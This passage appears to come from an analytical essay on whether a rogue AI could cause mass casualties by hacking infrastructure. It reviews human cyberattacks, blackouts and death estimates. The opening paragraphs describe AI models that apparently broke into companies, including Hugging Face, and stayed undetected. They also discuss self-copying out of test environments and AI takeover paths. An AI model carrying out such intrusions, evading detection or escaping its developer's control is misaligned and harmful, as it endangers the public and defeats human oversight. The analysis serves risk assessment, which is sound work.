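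If models that make little effort to hide can go unnoticed for months, a model that does try could presumably last longer. The known cases are also a biased sample, because they include only intrusions that somebody found. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious as these four. That is reassuring about Anthropic's models up to that point, but it isn't evidence about models that other people run.

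Not knowing who is behind an attack may be a more immediate danger than sabotage. When Hugging Face announced the attack, it didn't know which model was responsible. Schneier pointed out that if it had been a Chinese company's model, the attack would have caused an international crisis. In this case, a company had some data stolen, and the model was identified within days. A government that had just lost part of its power grid might respond before it knew who was responsible.

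These models also never had to keep themselves running. Anthropic found that Claude hadn't copied itself out of its test environments, and the models that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers, where OpenAI could switch them off once it knew what they were doing. An AI trying to take permanent control would have to run somewhere its developer couldn't reach.

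## What cyberattacks have done to power, transport and industry

None of the AI models that broke into real companies is known to have tried to damage physical equipment. Human hackers have tried several times since 2010, and their attacks are the most direct evidence on the second link, from hacked computers to physical harm. These attacks have destroyed machines, stopped factories for weeks and cut off electricity, but no publicly known cyberattack has left a whole city without power for even a day.

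The table lists the best-known cases, plus the largest known cases from 2026. A "customer" is one electricity account, which often covers a whole household.

| Attack | What it affected | Duration | Cost | How service returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered 2010 | About 1,000 machines at one Iranian plant | Months | Not published | Iran replaced the machines |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | About 225,000 electricity customers | Up to 6 hours | Not published | Staff restored power by hand |
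| Ukraine, December 2016 | About a fifth of Kyiv's power use at that hour | About 1 hour | Not published | Staff restored power by hand |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Companies worldwide, including the shipping line Maersk | About 10 days for Maersk to rebuild its network | About $10 billion in total, $250–300 million for Maersk | Staff used manual workarounds while Maersk reinstalled its computers |
| Norsk Hydro, March 2019 | 22,000 computers at 170 sites | Weeks | About $70 million | Manual production, then backups |
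| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | A pipeline carrying about 45% of the US East Coast's fuel | 5 days | $4.4 million ransom, plus lost business | The company restarted the pipeline |
| Poland, December 2025 | More than 30 wind and solar sites, two heat and power plants | A short outage at one plant | Not published | Operators responded on site |
| US water systems, July 2026 | More than 100 systems targeted | Not published | Not published | Some utilities switched to manual operation |
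| UK power plant, July 2026 | One small plant | 4 days | Not published | Not published |

### Damage at single plants

The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Most experts believe that the United States and Israel made it. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Stuxnet wrecked about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges there, even though the plant had an air gap. Iran replaced them within months. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that Iran's ability to enrich uranium grew during the attack.

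By September 2010 Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers, according to the security company Symantec, but it is known to have done physical damage only at Natanz. Its makers had designed it to leave other equipment alone, so this doesn't rule out a worm that could damage many plants. However, they had to know exactly which machines Natanz used and how engineers had arranged them. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had tested the worm on centrifuges of the type used there.

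In 2017, hackers broke into the safety system that shuts down a Saudi petrochemical plant in an emergency. If they had disabled it, an accident could have killed workers. But they made a mistake that caused the system to shut the plant down safely, and investigators discovered the intrusion. A more skilful attacker might have avoided that mistake.

### How Ukrainian operators restored power by hand

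On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off power at three Ukrainian electricity companies within 30 minutes of each other. They had probably been inside the companies' networks for six months or more, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information. At one company alone, the hackers disconnected 30 substations. They also jammed a call centre so that customers couldn't report outages, and destroyed equipment that operators would have used to restore power remotely.

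The operators stopped relying on the remote controls. Substation staff had to intervene manually, according to CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, a case summary from a NATO-accredited research centre. CFR's *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine* reports that the outage lasted up to six hours in some areas. Two months later, the companies were still running their grids with limited controls.

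Crews could restore power by closing breakers manually because the hackers had destroyed controls and communications but left the lines and transformers intact. That wouldn't have been enough if the hackers had wrecked many large transformers, which can take a year or more to replace.

SANS and E-ISAC rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the outage was short and affected a small share of the country's customers. They warned that similar methods would work against infrastructure elsewhere. Kim Zetter reported in Wired in 2016 that many American grid control systems had no manual backup, so US crews might have needed much longer to restore power.

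A year later, hackers attacked a transmission substation near Kyiv and cut off about a fifth of the city's power for about an hour. Staff again restored it by hand. Joe Slowik, an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, concluded in 2019 that the hackers had also tried to disable protective devices so that equipment might be damaged when operators turned the power back on. That part of the attack failed, but it shows that an attacker can plan for operators to restore power by hand and try to make doing so dangerous. An AI that had read every utility's recovery manual could presumably do this more often.

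Hackers also cut off heating to more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv, Ukraine, for almost two days of freezing weather in January 2024, according to Dragos. An outage like this could kill people if it lasted for weeks, but again engineers repaired the system before then.

### Poland in 2025, and the attacks of 2026

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, hackers attacked more than 30 wind and solar sites in Poland and damaged the equipment that lets the grid company monitor and control them remotely. The sites kept generating electricity, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team. The hackers had also spent a long time inside the network of a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. When they tried to wipe the plant's computers, security software blocked them.

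In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed that the hackers had done more at a smaller plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 residents. They shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. The operators responded quickly, the outage was short, and residents still had heat. Investigators took more than three months to work out how the hackers had got in.

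Experts disagreed about who carried out the attack. CERT Polska linked it to a group that analysts connect with Russia's security service, the FSB. The security companies ESET and Dragos named a different group, with moderate confidence (The Hacker News, 2026).

In July 2026, hackers attacked many small American water systems. Vicens (2026) reported in *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’* that more than 30 were in Minnesota, where the state's IT agency initially knew of no city asking residents to change how they used water. Three days later, Lyngaas (2026) reported in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* that some utilities in the affected states had told customers to boil their water and had switched to manual operation. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, eventually counted more than 100 systems targeted that month, according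 to Kovacs (2026) in *CISA*.

CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* reports that the United States has about 152,000 public water systems, many of them poorly defended. The hackers targeted roughly one in 1,500 of them. This small share is weak evidence that water systems are hard to attack, because the hackers may have chosen to stop there. The attacks are better evidence that some small utilities can still run by hand at short notice.

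Officials suspected Iranian hackers, but DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*, found no direct evidence of this in a memo to the water industry. News outlets also linked Iran to an attack that month on a small British power plant. *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the plant was offline for four days, with no noticeable effect on the national supply. Other power stations could make up for its lost output, but they couldn't have done so if hackers had stopped most of them at once.

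### How Maersk, Norsk Hydro and Colonial recovered

Attackers aimed the NotPetya malware at Ukraine in June 2017, but it spread to companies around the world. In Ukraine it hit banks, hospitals and power companies, and staff at Chernobyl had to measure radiation by hand. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

Maersk, which then carried nearly a fifth of the world's shipping containers, lost almost all of its computer network. The ships could still sail, but staff at many of its port terminals couldn't tell which containers to load or release to trucks. Employees took bookings through private email and messaging apps, and wrote lists on paper. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, while the volume it shipped fell by only 20%.

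Luck made this recovery much faster. Maersk kept about 150 copies of the records its network used to identify users and control what they could do. The copies updated one another, so no one had planned for losing all of them at once. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018 that the only surviving copy was in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the office before the worm arrived. An employee flew the data to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who took it to Britain.

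In March 2019, criminals locked the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with 35,000 employees, and the company had to switch to pen and paper. Its smelters kept running with more manual work than usual. The BBC reported that some retired workers came back to help run production lines the old way. The division that shapes aluminium into parts at first produced only about half its normal output, and some lines stopped. Within about a week, most of the division was back to 70–80% of normal output. Hydro refused to pay the ransom and restored its systems from backups.

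Hydro could keep producing because its staff knew the machines and could get orders and settings from paper, phones and unaffected computers. A factory that has to coordinate thousands of parts may not be able to work this way. When hackers attacked the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in September 2025, it stopped production for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British group that classifies major cyberattacks, estimated that the attack cost the British economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations.

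In 2021, criminals locked business computers at Colonial Pipeline, and the company shut down its fuel pipeline as a precaution. Thousands of filling stations ran out of fuel, partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks. The criminals said publicly that they wanted to make money, not create problems for society. Hackers can therefore stop essential equipment they can't control, if its owners no longer trust their own computers. But the owners can also choose to restart it. If people had been dying for lack of fuel, Colonial would probably have accepted more risk to get the pipeline running.

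In 2022 the US pipeline regulator proposed fining Colonial nearly $1 million, mostly because it believed the company had failed to plan adequately for a manual shutdown and restart of its pipeline. The regulator said this made the national disruption worse.

### Which services can run by hand

Ukraine's electricity companies could send staff to the substations because they had enough people and the outage was regional. Suppose the region around Eastvale has 600 substations, and an attacker opens the breakers at all of them without damaging anything. If 40 crews each need 90 minutes per substation, including the drive, they can switch everything back on in

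600 ÷ 40 × 1.5 hours = 22.5 hours.

This assumes that the crews work in shifts, have fuel and working radios, and can draw power from the rest of the grid. Operating by hand for months takes far more people. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at a substation around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays and sickness. Eastvale's electricity company would need around 3,000 people for all 600 substations. In practice, it would staff the most important ones and accept that faults elsewhere would take longer to fix.

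Water systems have some advantages over power grids. A utility can store water in a raised tank, often about a day's supply, and gravity keeps it flowing if the pumps stop. Staff can open valves and measure chlorine by hand. But a small utility may have only one or two qualified operators, too few to run it by hand around the clock for a month. A notice to boil water helps only if people have fuel or electricity, and boiling doesn't remove chemical contamination.

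A cyberattack on a port may disrupt the paperwork but leave the cranes working. After an intrusion in November 2023, the port operator DP World disconnected its Australian terminals from the internet. These terminals handle about 40% of the country's container trade. Workers could still unload ships, but trucks couldn't take the containers away for three days, and about 30,000 piled up. A port can operate this way for a while, but eventually it runs out of space.

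Payments are harder to run by hand than they used to be, because many customers carry no cash. In July 2021 an attack on a software supplier disabled the tills of Coop, a Swedish supermarket chain. Coop closed most of its roughly 800 shops because staff could not take payment, although there was food on the shelves. In an emergency, a shop could give customers credit or a government could order it to hand out food. When a strike closed Ireland's main banks for about six months in 1970, people paid with cheques that nobody could cash until the banks reopened. The economist Antoin Murphy thought this worked largely because shopkeepers and publicans knew their customers well enough to judge who would pay. This would be harder in a large supermarket today, because cashiers know very few of their customers.

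Food distribution depends on computers, even if farms and lorries can work without them. United Natural Foods, the main supplier of the American grocery chain Whole Foods, shut down much of its network after an attack in June 2025. It used manual workarounds, but some shelves emptied, and it took about three weeks to restore its main systems. The company estimated that it lost $350–400 million in sales. Shoppers could still go to supermarkets that used other suppliers. If every large distributor's systems failed at once, there would still be food, but staff would have to work out by hand which of thousands of shops needed it and which lorries to send.

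Hospitals can run on paper records for at least a month, as Johnson Memorial did, but they still need electricity, water and deliveries. Most of these services depend on others in the same way. A port crew can't drive to work without fuel, and a fuel company can't easily pay its drivers without banks. Most of the cases above show how people cope when one service fails and the others keep working, so they are much weaker evidence about what happens when all of them fail.

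### Why manual skills are disappearing

A manual fallback is useful only if somebody knows how to work it. Hydro could call on retired workers in 2019, but it may not have that option in 2039. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people with the hardest job, taking over when something goes wrong, but deprives them of the practice they need to do it well.

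Pilots seem to lose the mental skills of manual flying before the physical ones. In 2014 the NASA researcher Stephen Casner and his colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots were a little rusty at controlling the plane by hand but still did it fairly well. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and noticing failed instruments. If grid operators are similar, a crew could probably still close breakers but might have forgotten the right order.

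AI may quickly make this worse. A 2025 study in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology looked at experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, they found growths in 28.4% of patients before they started using it, but in only 22.4% a few months later. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may have caused part of the drop, but it suggests that even experts can lose skills within months, long before a generation of workers retires.

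The United States has tried to preserve some manual control of its grid. After the 2015 attack on Ukraine, Senators Angus King and Jim Risch proposed replacing some key digital controls with simpler ones, including some operated by hand. In 2019, Congress passed a version of their bill that set up a two-year pilot programme at national laboratories. The defence research agency DARPA also had engineers practise restarting an isolated grid on Plum Island, near New York, while a team of hackers interfered. These programmes are small compared with the amount of new digital equipment that utilities are installing.

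Dubber and Lazar want each system to be able to cut itself off and keep working at a lower level, but they explicitly reject a wholesale return to manual operation. Their approach could mean a mechanical limit on pump speed that no software can override, or a yearly drill in which the night shift runs a plant with the screens off. Such a drill would cost Eastvale's water company a few nights of overtime.

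### The case against cyberwar

Some scholars think this history shows that cyberattacks are a weak weapon. In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, a 2012 article that later became a book, the political scientist Thomas Rid argued that an act of war must be violent, be meant to force an enemy to do something, and have a political purpose. He knew of no cyberattack that met all three conditions. He regarded cyberattacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion, and pointed out that none had killed anyone. The research on deaths during hospital attacks has since weakened that last point, but the death tolls are still tiny by the standards of war.

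Erik Gartzke, another political scientist, argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that damage from cyberattacks is usually temporary, so it mainly helps an attacker who can exploit it, normally with soldiers, before it is repaired. This is a strong reason to doubt that a rogue AI with only computers could cause an existential catastrophe, but it's weaker if the AI can cause new failures faster than people repair the old ones.

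In a 2011 study for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Peter Sommer and Ian Brown similarly found that very few single cyber events could cause a global shock. One of the exceptions they gave was a successful attack on the basic technical rules that the whole internet relies on. They also worried about several cyber events happening at once, or one coinciding with another kind of disaster. Their finding is therefore least reassuring about an AI that could exploit a shared component and attack many services on the same day.

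More recent evidence supports the sceptics' early arguments. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that many experts consider the effects of past attacks small and reversible, and that hacking played a fairly limited role in Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He adds that this view may undervalue hacking as a way to collect information over a long time. Such long-term collection would matter to an AI that wanted control rather than destruction.

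In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer offered an explanation for the small effects. Hackers want to act quickly, do a lot of damage and stay in control of the results, but improving one of these usually makes the others worse. The Ukrainian attacks took months of preparation and were over within hours, while NotPetya spread very fast but hit companies its makers probably hadn't meant to harm. An AI could prepare much faster, and it might care less about control if it didn't mind whom it harmed.

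### Restraint, deterrence and Volt Typhoon

The sceptics' evidence comes from a small number of attackers, most of whom had reasons to hold back. Criminals need their victims to recover well enough to pay. Governments fear retaliation, and they may prefer to save their best access for a war. So we can't conclude that blacking out a large country is impossible just because no attacker has done it.

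Russia's war against Ukraine is a better test, because Russia has skilled hackers and has tried for years to destroy Ukraine's electricity supply. It has done far more damage with missiles and drones than with cyberattacks. The security company Mandiant reported that Russian hackers caused a power outage in October 2022 that coincided with missile strikes, but this was a small part of the campaign. Restraint is a poor explanation for hacking's small role. However, a country with missiles has less reason to perfect cyberattacks, which are slower and less reliable, while a rogue AI might have no other weapon. Ukraine's defenders had also been preparing since 2015, with help from Western governments and companies.

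Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state, is the clearest evidence that attackers are refraining from attacks they could carry out. Microsoft described the group publicly in May 2023. In February 2024, CISA, the NSA and the FBI announced that it had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of their networks for at least five years. The group showed little interest in ordinary espionage, and the agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war with the United States. China denies any involvement.

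One of the group's targets was a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, which supplies electricity and water. According to Dragos, the hackers were in its network for more than 300 days. The utility learned about them in late 2023, when the FBI called.

Volt Typhoon makes the first link, wide spread, look easier, because people stayed inside many essential services for years without advanced AI. It is less informative about the second link. The agencies found that the hackers had positioned themselves to move towards industrial control systems, but nobody knows how much damage they could have done there or how quickly crews would have repaired it. In Ukraine, three electricity companies had to recover at the same time, while the rest of the country was unaffected. An attack that used all of Volt Typhoon's access on one day would force far more crews to work by hand at once, some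 of them at utilities that had never practised it.

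## What happened when power and networks failed for other reasons

No known cyberattack has shut down a whole country's power grid, but in 2025 a technical fault shut down the grids of two countries at once. Accidents have crashed millions of computers in a morning, and storms have left an island short of electricity for most of a year. These cases are mostly evidence about the third link, from physical harm to mass death, because they show how many people die when services stop and how the survivors restore those services.

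Researchers count the deaths in two ways. Officials usually count people whose death a doctor or coroner linked to the event, which misses many indirect deaths, such as a heart patient whose ambulance came late. Statisticians instead estimate excess deaths:

excess deaths = deaths recorded − deaths expected without the disaster

Researchers calculate the expected number of deaths from earlier years, adjusting for the season and long-term trends. The method includes indirect deaths, but deaths also vary randomly from week to week, so it works badly for small disasters.

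### The CrowdStrike update

Microsoft estimated that the faulty CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024 crashed 8.5 million Windows computers (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*). Data Center Dynamics gives an estimate of 300,000 for the WannaCry worm of 2017. During the CrowdStrike outage, airlines grounded flights, banks went offline and hospitals cancelled appointments. The outage also affected police departments and emergency call centres (Nadeau, *Recent CrowdStrike outage*).

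The 8.5 million affected machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers. They caused so much disruption because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services, according to a Microsoft statement summarised in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices*. An attacker therefore wouldn't need to break into most of the world's computers to stop many services people depend on.

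CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but most of the crashed machines couldn't stay on long enough to download the correction. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reports that staff had to repair each computer by hand unless they could automate the work. Microsoft released a free repair tool that technicians could carry on a USB stick. Tech Monitor reports that CrowdStrike had more than 97% of its Windows software running again within about a week. No official count attributes any deaths to the outage.

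Suppose Eastvale has 3,000 crashed computers, six technicians, and a repair that takes 15 minutes per machine. Each technician would have 125 hours of work, or about three normal work weeks. If other hospitals lent Eastvale 20 technicians, each technician would have only 29 hours of work. In a worldwide attack, the other hospitals would need their own technicians.

The repair was also unusually simple because the update hadn't deleted any data, customers soon knew which file to remove, and they could trust CrowdStrike's instructions. After an attack through the same channel, customers would have to wonder whether the repair was another attack, and a computer they had fixed might crash again the next day.

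### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed completely. More than 50 million people lost power, and the outage also disrupted communications and transport. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found several interacting causes. The voltage rose too high and generators disconnected, which pushed the voltage up further. Automatic defences cut off some customers to reduce demand, but this couldn't stop a collapse caused by excess voltage.

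Other automatic equipment did work, separating Spain and Portugal from the rest of the European grid quickly enough to protect other countries, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*. Engineers therefore had a working grid next door when they began the restart. ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025) describes how they used power from France and Morocco, along with hydroelectric plants and other local generators.

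Some of the first attempts at a black start failed, and several lines kept disconnecting. But within three hours engineers had eight separate sections of the Spanish grid running, Power Peak Digest reports. Spain had 55% of its supply back by 22:55, according to *Blackout in Spain*, an article on the country's emergency medical services. Portugal's transmission grid was fully working at 00:22 and Spain's at 04:00. So engineers can restart a large national grid in less than a day, at least when the lines are intact and the neighbours have power.

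Officials confirmed seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal. Four of the eight died in fires or from carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas that generators and heaters can produce indoors. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, estimated 147 excess deaths in Spain over three days. Their 95% confidence interval ran from −35 to 330, so the true number could have been zero. The blackout also interrupted electronic reporting of deaths for a few days, though the missing reports arrived later.

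A second study, *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026), estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over the same three days, with a 95% range of 28 to 300. Its model accounted for temperature, public holidays and regional differences. It found no clear excess in Portugal, or in Spain over the full week. One possible explanation for the full-week result is that some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. One of the two studies found the largest effect at ages 65–84, and the other found it above 84. The blackout probably killed more people than were officially counted, but far fewer than a global catastrophe would.

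In a worldwide attack, France and Morocco might not be able to help, because their grids could be down too. Engineers also have to keep supply and demand closely matched in each small section of the grid during a restart, so an intruder who could disconnect a generator at the wrong moment might bring that section down again.

### How close Texas came to a black start

In February 2021, extreme cold froze power plants and gas wells in Texas while people were using record amounts of electricity to keep warm. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, had to cut customers off to stop the whole grid from collapsing. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a report by FERC, a US energy regulator, and NERC, which sets grid reliability standards.

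American grids run at 60 hertz (cycles per second), and the frequency drops when generators can't meet demand. Generators in Texas may disconnect automatically if the frequency stays at or below 59.4 hertz for more than nine minutes. Early on 15 February, it stayed below that level for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. After another 4 minutes and 37 seconds, the grid could have lost about 17,000 more megawatts of generation, roughly a quarter of its record winter demand, which might have caused a total blackout.

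ERCOT had 28 generating units that were meant to be capable of a black start. At about the most dangerous moment, six were out of service or working at reduced power. At some point during the cold spell, 82% of the 28 failed or lost some capacity. All of them used natural gas as their main fuel, and gas was running short. This was a common-mode failure, in which the same cold that nearly brought down the grid also disabled many of the units meant to restart it.

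Power and gas also depended on each other. Some of ERCOT's deliberate power cuts hit gas facilities that supplied power stations. When the city of Denton lost its gas supply, it had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumps. Across the state, cities told more than 14 million people to boil their water.

Texas didn't have to restart its grid, but if it had, it couldn't have relied on its neighbours, because its links to other grids could carry only about 1,220 megawatts, less than 2% of its record winter demand. Estimates of how long a black start would have taken are therefore much longer than in Spain. The American-Statesman's *Texans pay millions for units that can restart power grid* gives a range from several hours to several weeks. Texas Public Radio's *If The Texas Power Grid Had Gone Down* (2021) suggests that damaged equipment and poor communications could make it longer still.

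Svitek (2022) reported that Texas's final official death toll was 246, and that nearly two-thirds died of hypothermia. BuzzFeed News (2021) estimated 702 excess deaths in the worst week alone, with a range of 426 to 978, excluding deaths from COVID-19. KUT (2021), an Austin radio station, reported that neighbouring states that had the same storm without such widespread outages showed no spike in deaths. This suggests that the outages contributed to the deaths in Texas, although homes further north may also be better insulated.

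A comparison within Texas had a similar result. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* found that loss of power or water at 231 nursing homes was associated with slightly higher mortality. Having staff there to look after residents probably helped keep the effect small.

Texas got little electricity from outside, so in this respect it is a fairly good model of a worldwide attack. But other states could still send food, water and fuel, which they might not be able to do if they had lost power too. The weather also warmed up after about a week, while an attacker who still had access could continue for longer.

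### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and knocked out power to almost the whole island of about 3.3 million people. The wind destroyed much of the island's power lines and poles, and the power company was already bankrupt. Only a little over half of customers had electricity at the end of December. It took about 11 months to reconnect nearly everyone, with help from the US Army Corps of Engineers and crews from mainland power companies.

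Estimates of the deaths differ enormously. The first official count, 64, missed deaths because doctors often hadn't recorded the storm's role on death certificates. A Harvard-led study in 2018 estimated the island's total from the few dozen deaths reported in interviews with 3,299 households. The Puerto Rican government accepted a different estimate, which George Washington University had based on death records. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* cites a later review of the evidence that suggests a similar or slightly higher figure.

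| Estimate | Period | Method | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official count | Last months of 2017 | Deaths officially linked to the storm | 64 |
| BuzzFeed News | First six weeks | Excess deaths | 961 |
| The New York Times | 20 September to 31 October 2017 | Excess deaths | 1,052 |
| Harvard-led survey | To the end of 2017 | Household interviews | 4,645 (range 793–8,498) |
| George Washington University | September 2017 to February 2018 | Excess deaths, adjusted for people leaving | 2,975 |
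| Later review | September 2017 to early spring 2018 | Comparison of several estimates | 3,000–3,500 |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods, and people kept dying after October. The survey's range is wide because a few more deaths in its sample would have changed the estimated total by hundreds. That range includes all the other estimates except the official count of 64.

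Adjusting for people who leave can also change the estimate of excess deaths. Suppose an island normally has 2,500 deaths a month and 8% of its people leave. If they were as likely to die as those who stayed, the island should then have only 2,300 deaths a month. If it still has 2,500, there are 200 excess deaths a month, which a researcher who ignores the departures would miss.

The best estimate is probably about 3,000 deaths in Puerto Rico, or about one in 1,100 residents. The power failure didn't cause all of them, because the hurricane also flooded homes, blocked roads and cut off water. Despite all this, and although many people had no electricity for months, society there didn't collapse.

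It did depend heavily on the rest of the United States, which sent fuel, food, generators and repair crews, and took in many of the people who left. A worldwide attack could remove all that help, and there would be nowhere better to go. But hackers can't knock down thousands of electricity poles. Unless they also destroyed equipment that is hard to replace, crews might have far less to rebuild.

### Losing the internet but not the electricity

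In August 2019, the Indian government cut phone and internet connections in the Kashmir Valley, where about 7 million people live, when it ended the region's autonomy. Service returned to landlines over the following weeks and to many mobile phones in October. Most people had no internet until late January 2020, when the government allowed slow connections to a list of approved sites. The government didn't restore fast mobile internet until February 2021.

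During the shutdown, people took trains to a town outside the valley to fill in online forms. Journalists queued for a few government computers. The region's chamber of commerce estimated losses of about $2.4 billion in the first four months, though a curfew and strikes caused part of this. The New York Times reported in October 2019 that, according to hospital officials, at least a dozen patients had died because they couldn't call an ambulance or reach a hospital in time. There is no good estimate of total deaths, but nothing suggests they were on the scale of Puerto Rico's.

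In January 2022, a volcanic eruption broke the undersea cable that linked Tonga, a country of about 100,000 people, to the rest of the world. The main island was without the cable for five weeks, with only limited satellite connections, until a repair ship came from Papua New Guinea.

These cases suggest that people can live without the internet for months if they still have electricity, food and some form of government. But Kashmir's shops could still get goods from suppliers whose computers worked, and its banks belonged to a national system that was online. A worldwide shutdown would also disconnect the suppliers, the banks' data centres and the company that owns the repair ship. So Kashmir is much better evidence of how individuals cope without the internet than of how global trade would cope.

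The outcome was much worse in Tigray, a region of Ethiopia with about 6 million people. During the war that began in November 2020, the region went without phones, internet, electricity and banking for long periods, while the government restricted deliveries of food and medicine. Researchers at Ghent University estimated that hundreds of thousands of civilians died, although others dispute the figure. The fighting and the siege make it impossible to say how many would have died from the loss of services alone. But Tigray shows that such a loss can be much deadlier when an army keeps help out, which an AI on the internet would need some other way to do.

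### The case against "cyber-doom"

In *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2011), the communication scholar Sean Lawson argues that people who predict social collapse after a cyberattack are repeating an old mistake. He accepts for the sake of argument that hackers could disrupt or destroy infrastructure on a mass scale, but concludes from past disasters that society probably wouldn't collapse as a result.

In the 1920s, military theorists thought that a modern country was so complex and interdependent that bombing could paralyse it almost at once. In the Second World War, bombing destroyed many cities and caused terrible suffering, but British and American studies found little chaos or looting. Britain, Germany and Italy all generated more electricity during the war. In Hiroshima, survivors began rescuing each other within minutes of the atomic bomb. Within a day, people had restored power to some areas,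 and bank employees had gathered in one branch and begun making payments.

Lawson finds the same pattern in peacetime. When about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power in August 2003, New Yorkers went into the streets to direct traffic. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, volunteers helped evacuate nearly half a million people from Lower Manhattan without a central plan. Some people looted after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, but many more helped each other. The sociologists Lawson cites have found for decades that panic is rare in disasters and that the first rescuers are usually the victims themselves.

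This is good evidence that people don't usually turn on each other during blackouts, but there are exceptions. During a blackout of about a day in New York in July 1977, people looted or damaged more than 1,600 shops, and police arrested over 3,000 people. The city was in a deep economic crisis at the time. Lawson says that poor communities with weak social ties or corrupt governments cope worse, so the 1977 blackout fits his wider theory, though not his claim about blackouts.

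His claim about deaths is weaker. He wrote that the 2003 blackout caused "few if any deaths", though he mentioned a report of up to eleven in a footnote. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite a later study, published in 2012, that linked the blackout to a 122% rise in accidental deaths and a 25% rise in other deaths. It estimated about 90 excess deaths in New York City alone. That is no threat to civilisation, but it shows that a blackout can kill people even when others behave admirably, since neighbours can't replace equipment such as dialysis machines.

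The wartime evidence is the most relevant to a continuing attack, because bombers kept returning and repair crews had to work between raids, but it is mixed. Germany's war production held up surprisingly well until 1944, then collapsed over the following months, largely because Allied bombers wrecked the railways and canals that carried its coal. A modern economy can absorb many attacks but still fail when an enemy repeatedly hits something the rest of the economy depends on. Even so, most Germans survived, and Germany recovered with a lot of help from abroad.

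### Repairs that somebody is trying to stop

After an accident, every repair brings the system closer to normal. In a continuing attack, crews might have to repair the same things again and again. Suppose that each day they restore a share r of the services that are down, and the attacker knocks out a share a of those that are working. The share that is down eventually settles at

a ÷ (a + r).

In the accidents, nothing kept disabling services once the initial failure was over, so everything eventually came back. If crews restore half of the broken services each day and an attacker disables 10% of the working ones, the share that is down settles at about 17%. If crews have no outside help and can restore only 5% a day, it settles at about 67%. The loss of outside help and the attacker's persistence therefore each make the other more damaging.

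The formula assumes that the attacker never runs out of ways in. Switching to manual operation would bring *a* down towards zero, but *r* would also fall, because someone operating a substation by hand isn't available to repair another.

The table shows how deadly each case was and what advantages it had that a worldwide, continuing attack would take away. The Texas figure assumes that all the excess deaths were among people who lost power.

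| Case | Excess deaths per million people | What the attack would remove |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Not known | Spare technicians and a trusted source of repairs |
| Spain, 2025 | About 3 | Electricity from neighbours and an undisturbed restart |
| Texas, 2021 | About 160 | Supplies from other states and an end to the emergency after a week |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | About 900 | Crews, fuel and food from the mainland, and the chance to leave |
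| Kashmir, 2019–20 | Not known | Suppliers, banks and data centres that still worked elsewhere |

If the whole world had Puerto Rico's death rate from Hurricane Maria, about 7 million people would die. That is roughly the official worldwide death toll of COVID-19, and less than 0.1% of humanity. Hacking would have to be more than 100 times as deadly as Maria to kill one person in ten.

Help from outside kept Puerto Rico's death rate down. Most of the island's food comes by ship, and the ships kept coming. None of these cases shows what would happen if every country were short of electricity and fuel at the same time and none could send help.

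## Estimates of deaths and recovery after a long loss of power and industry

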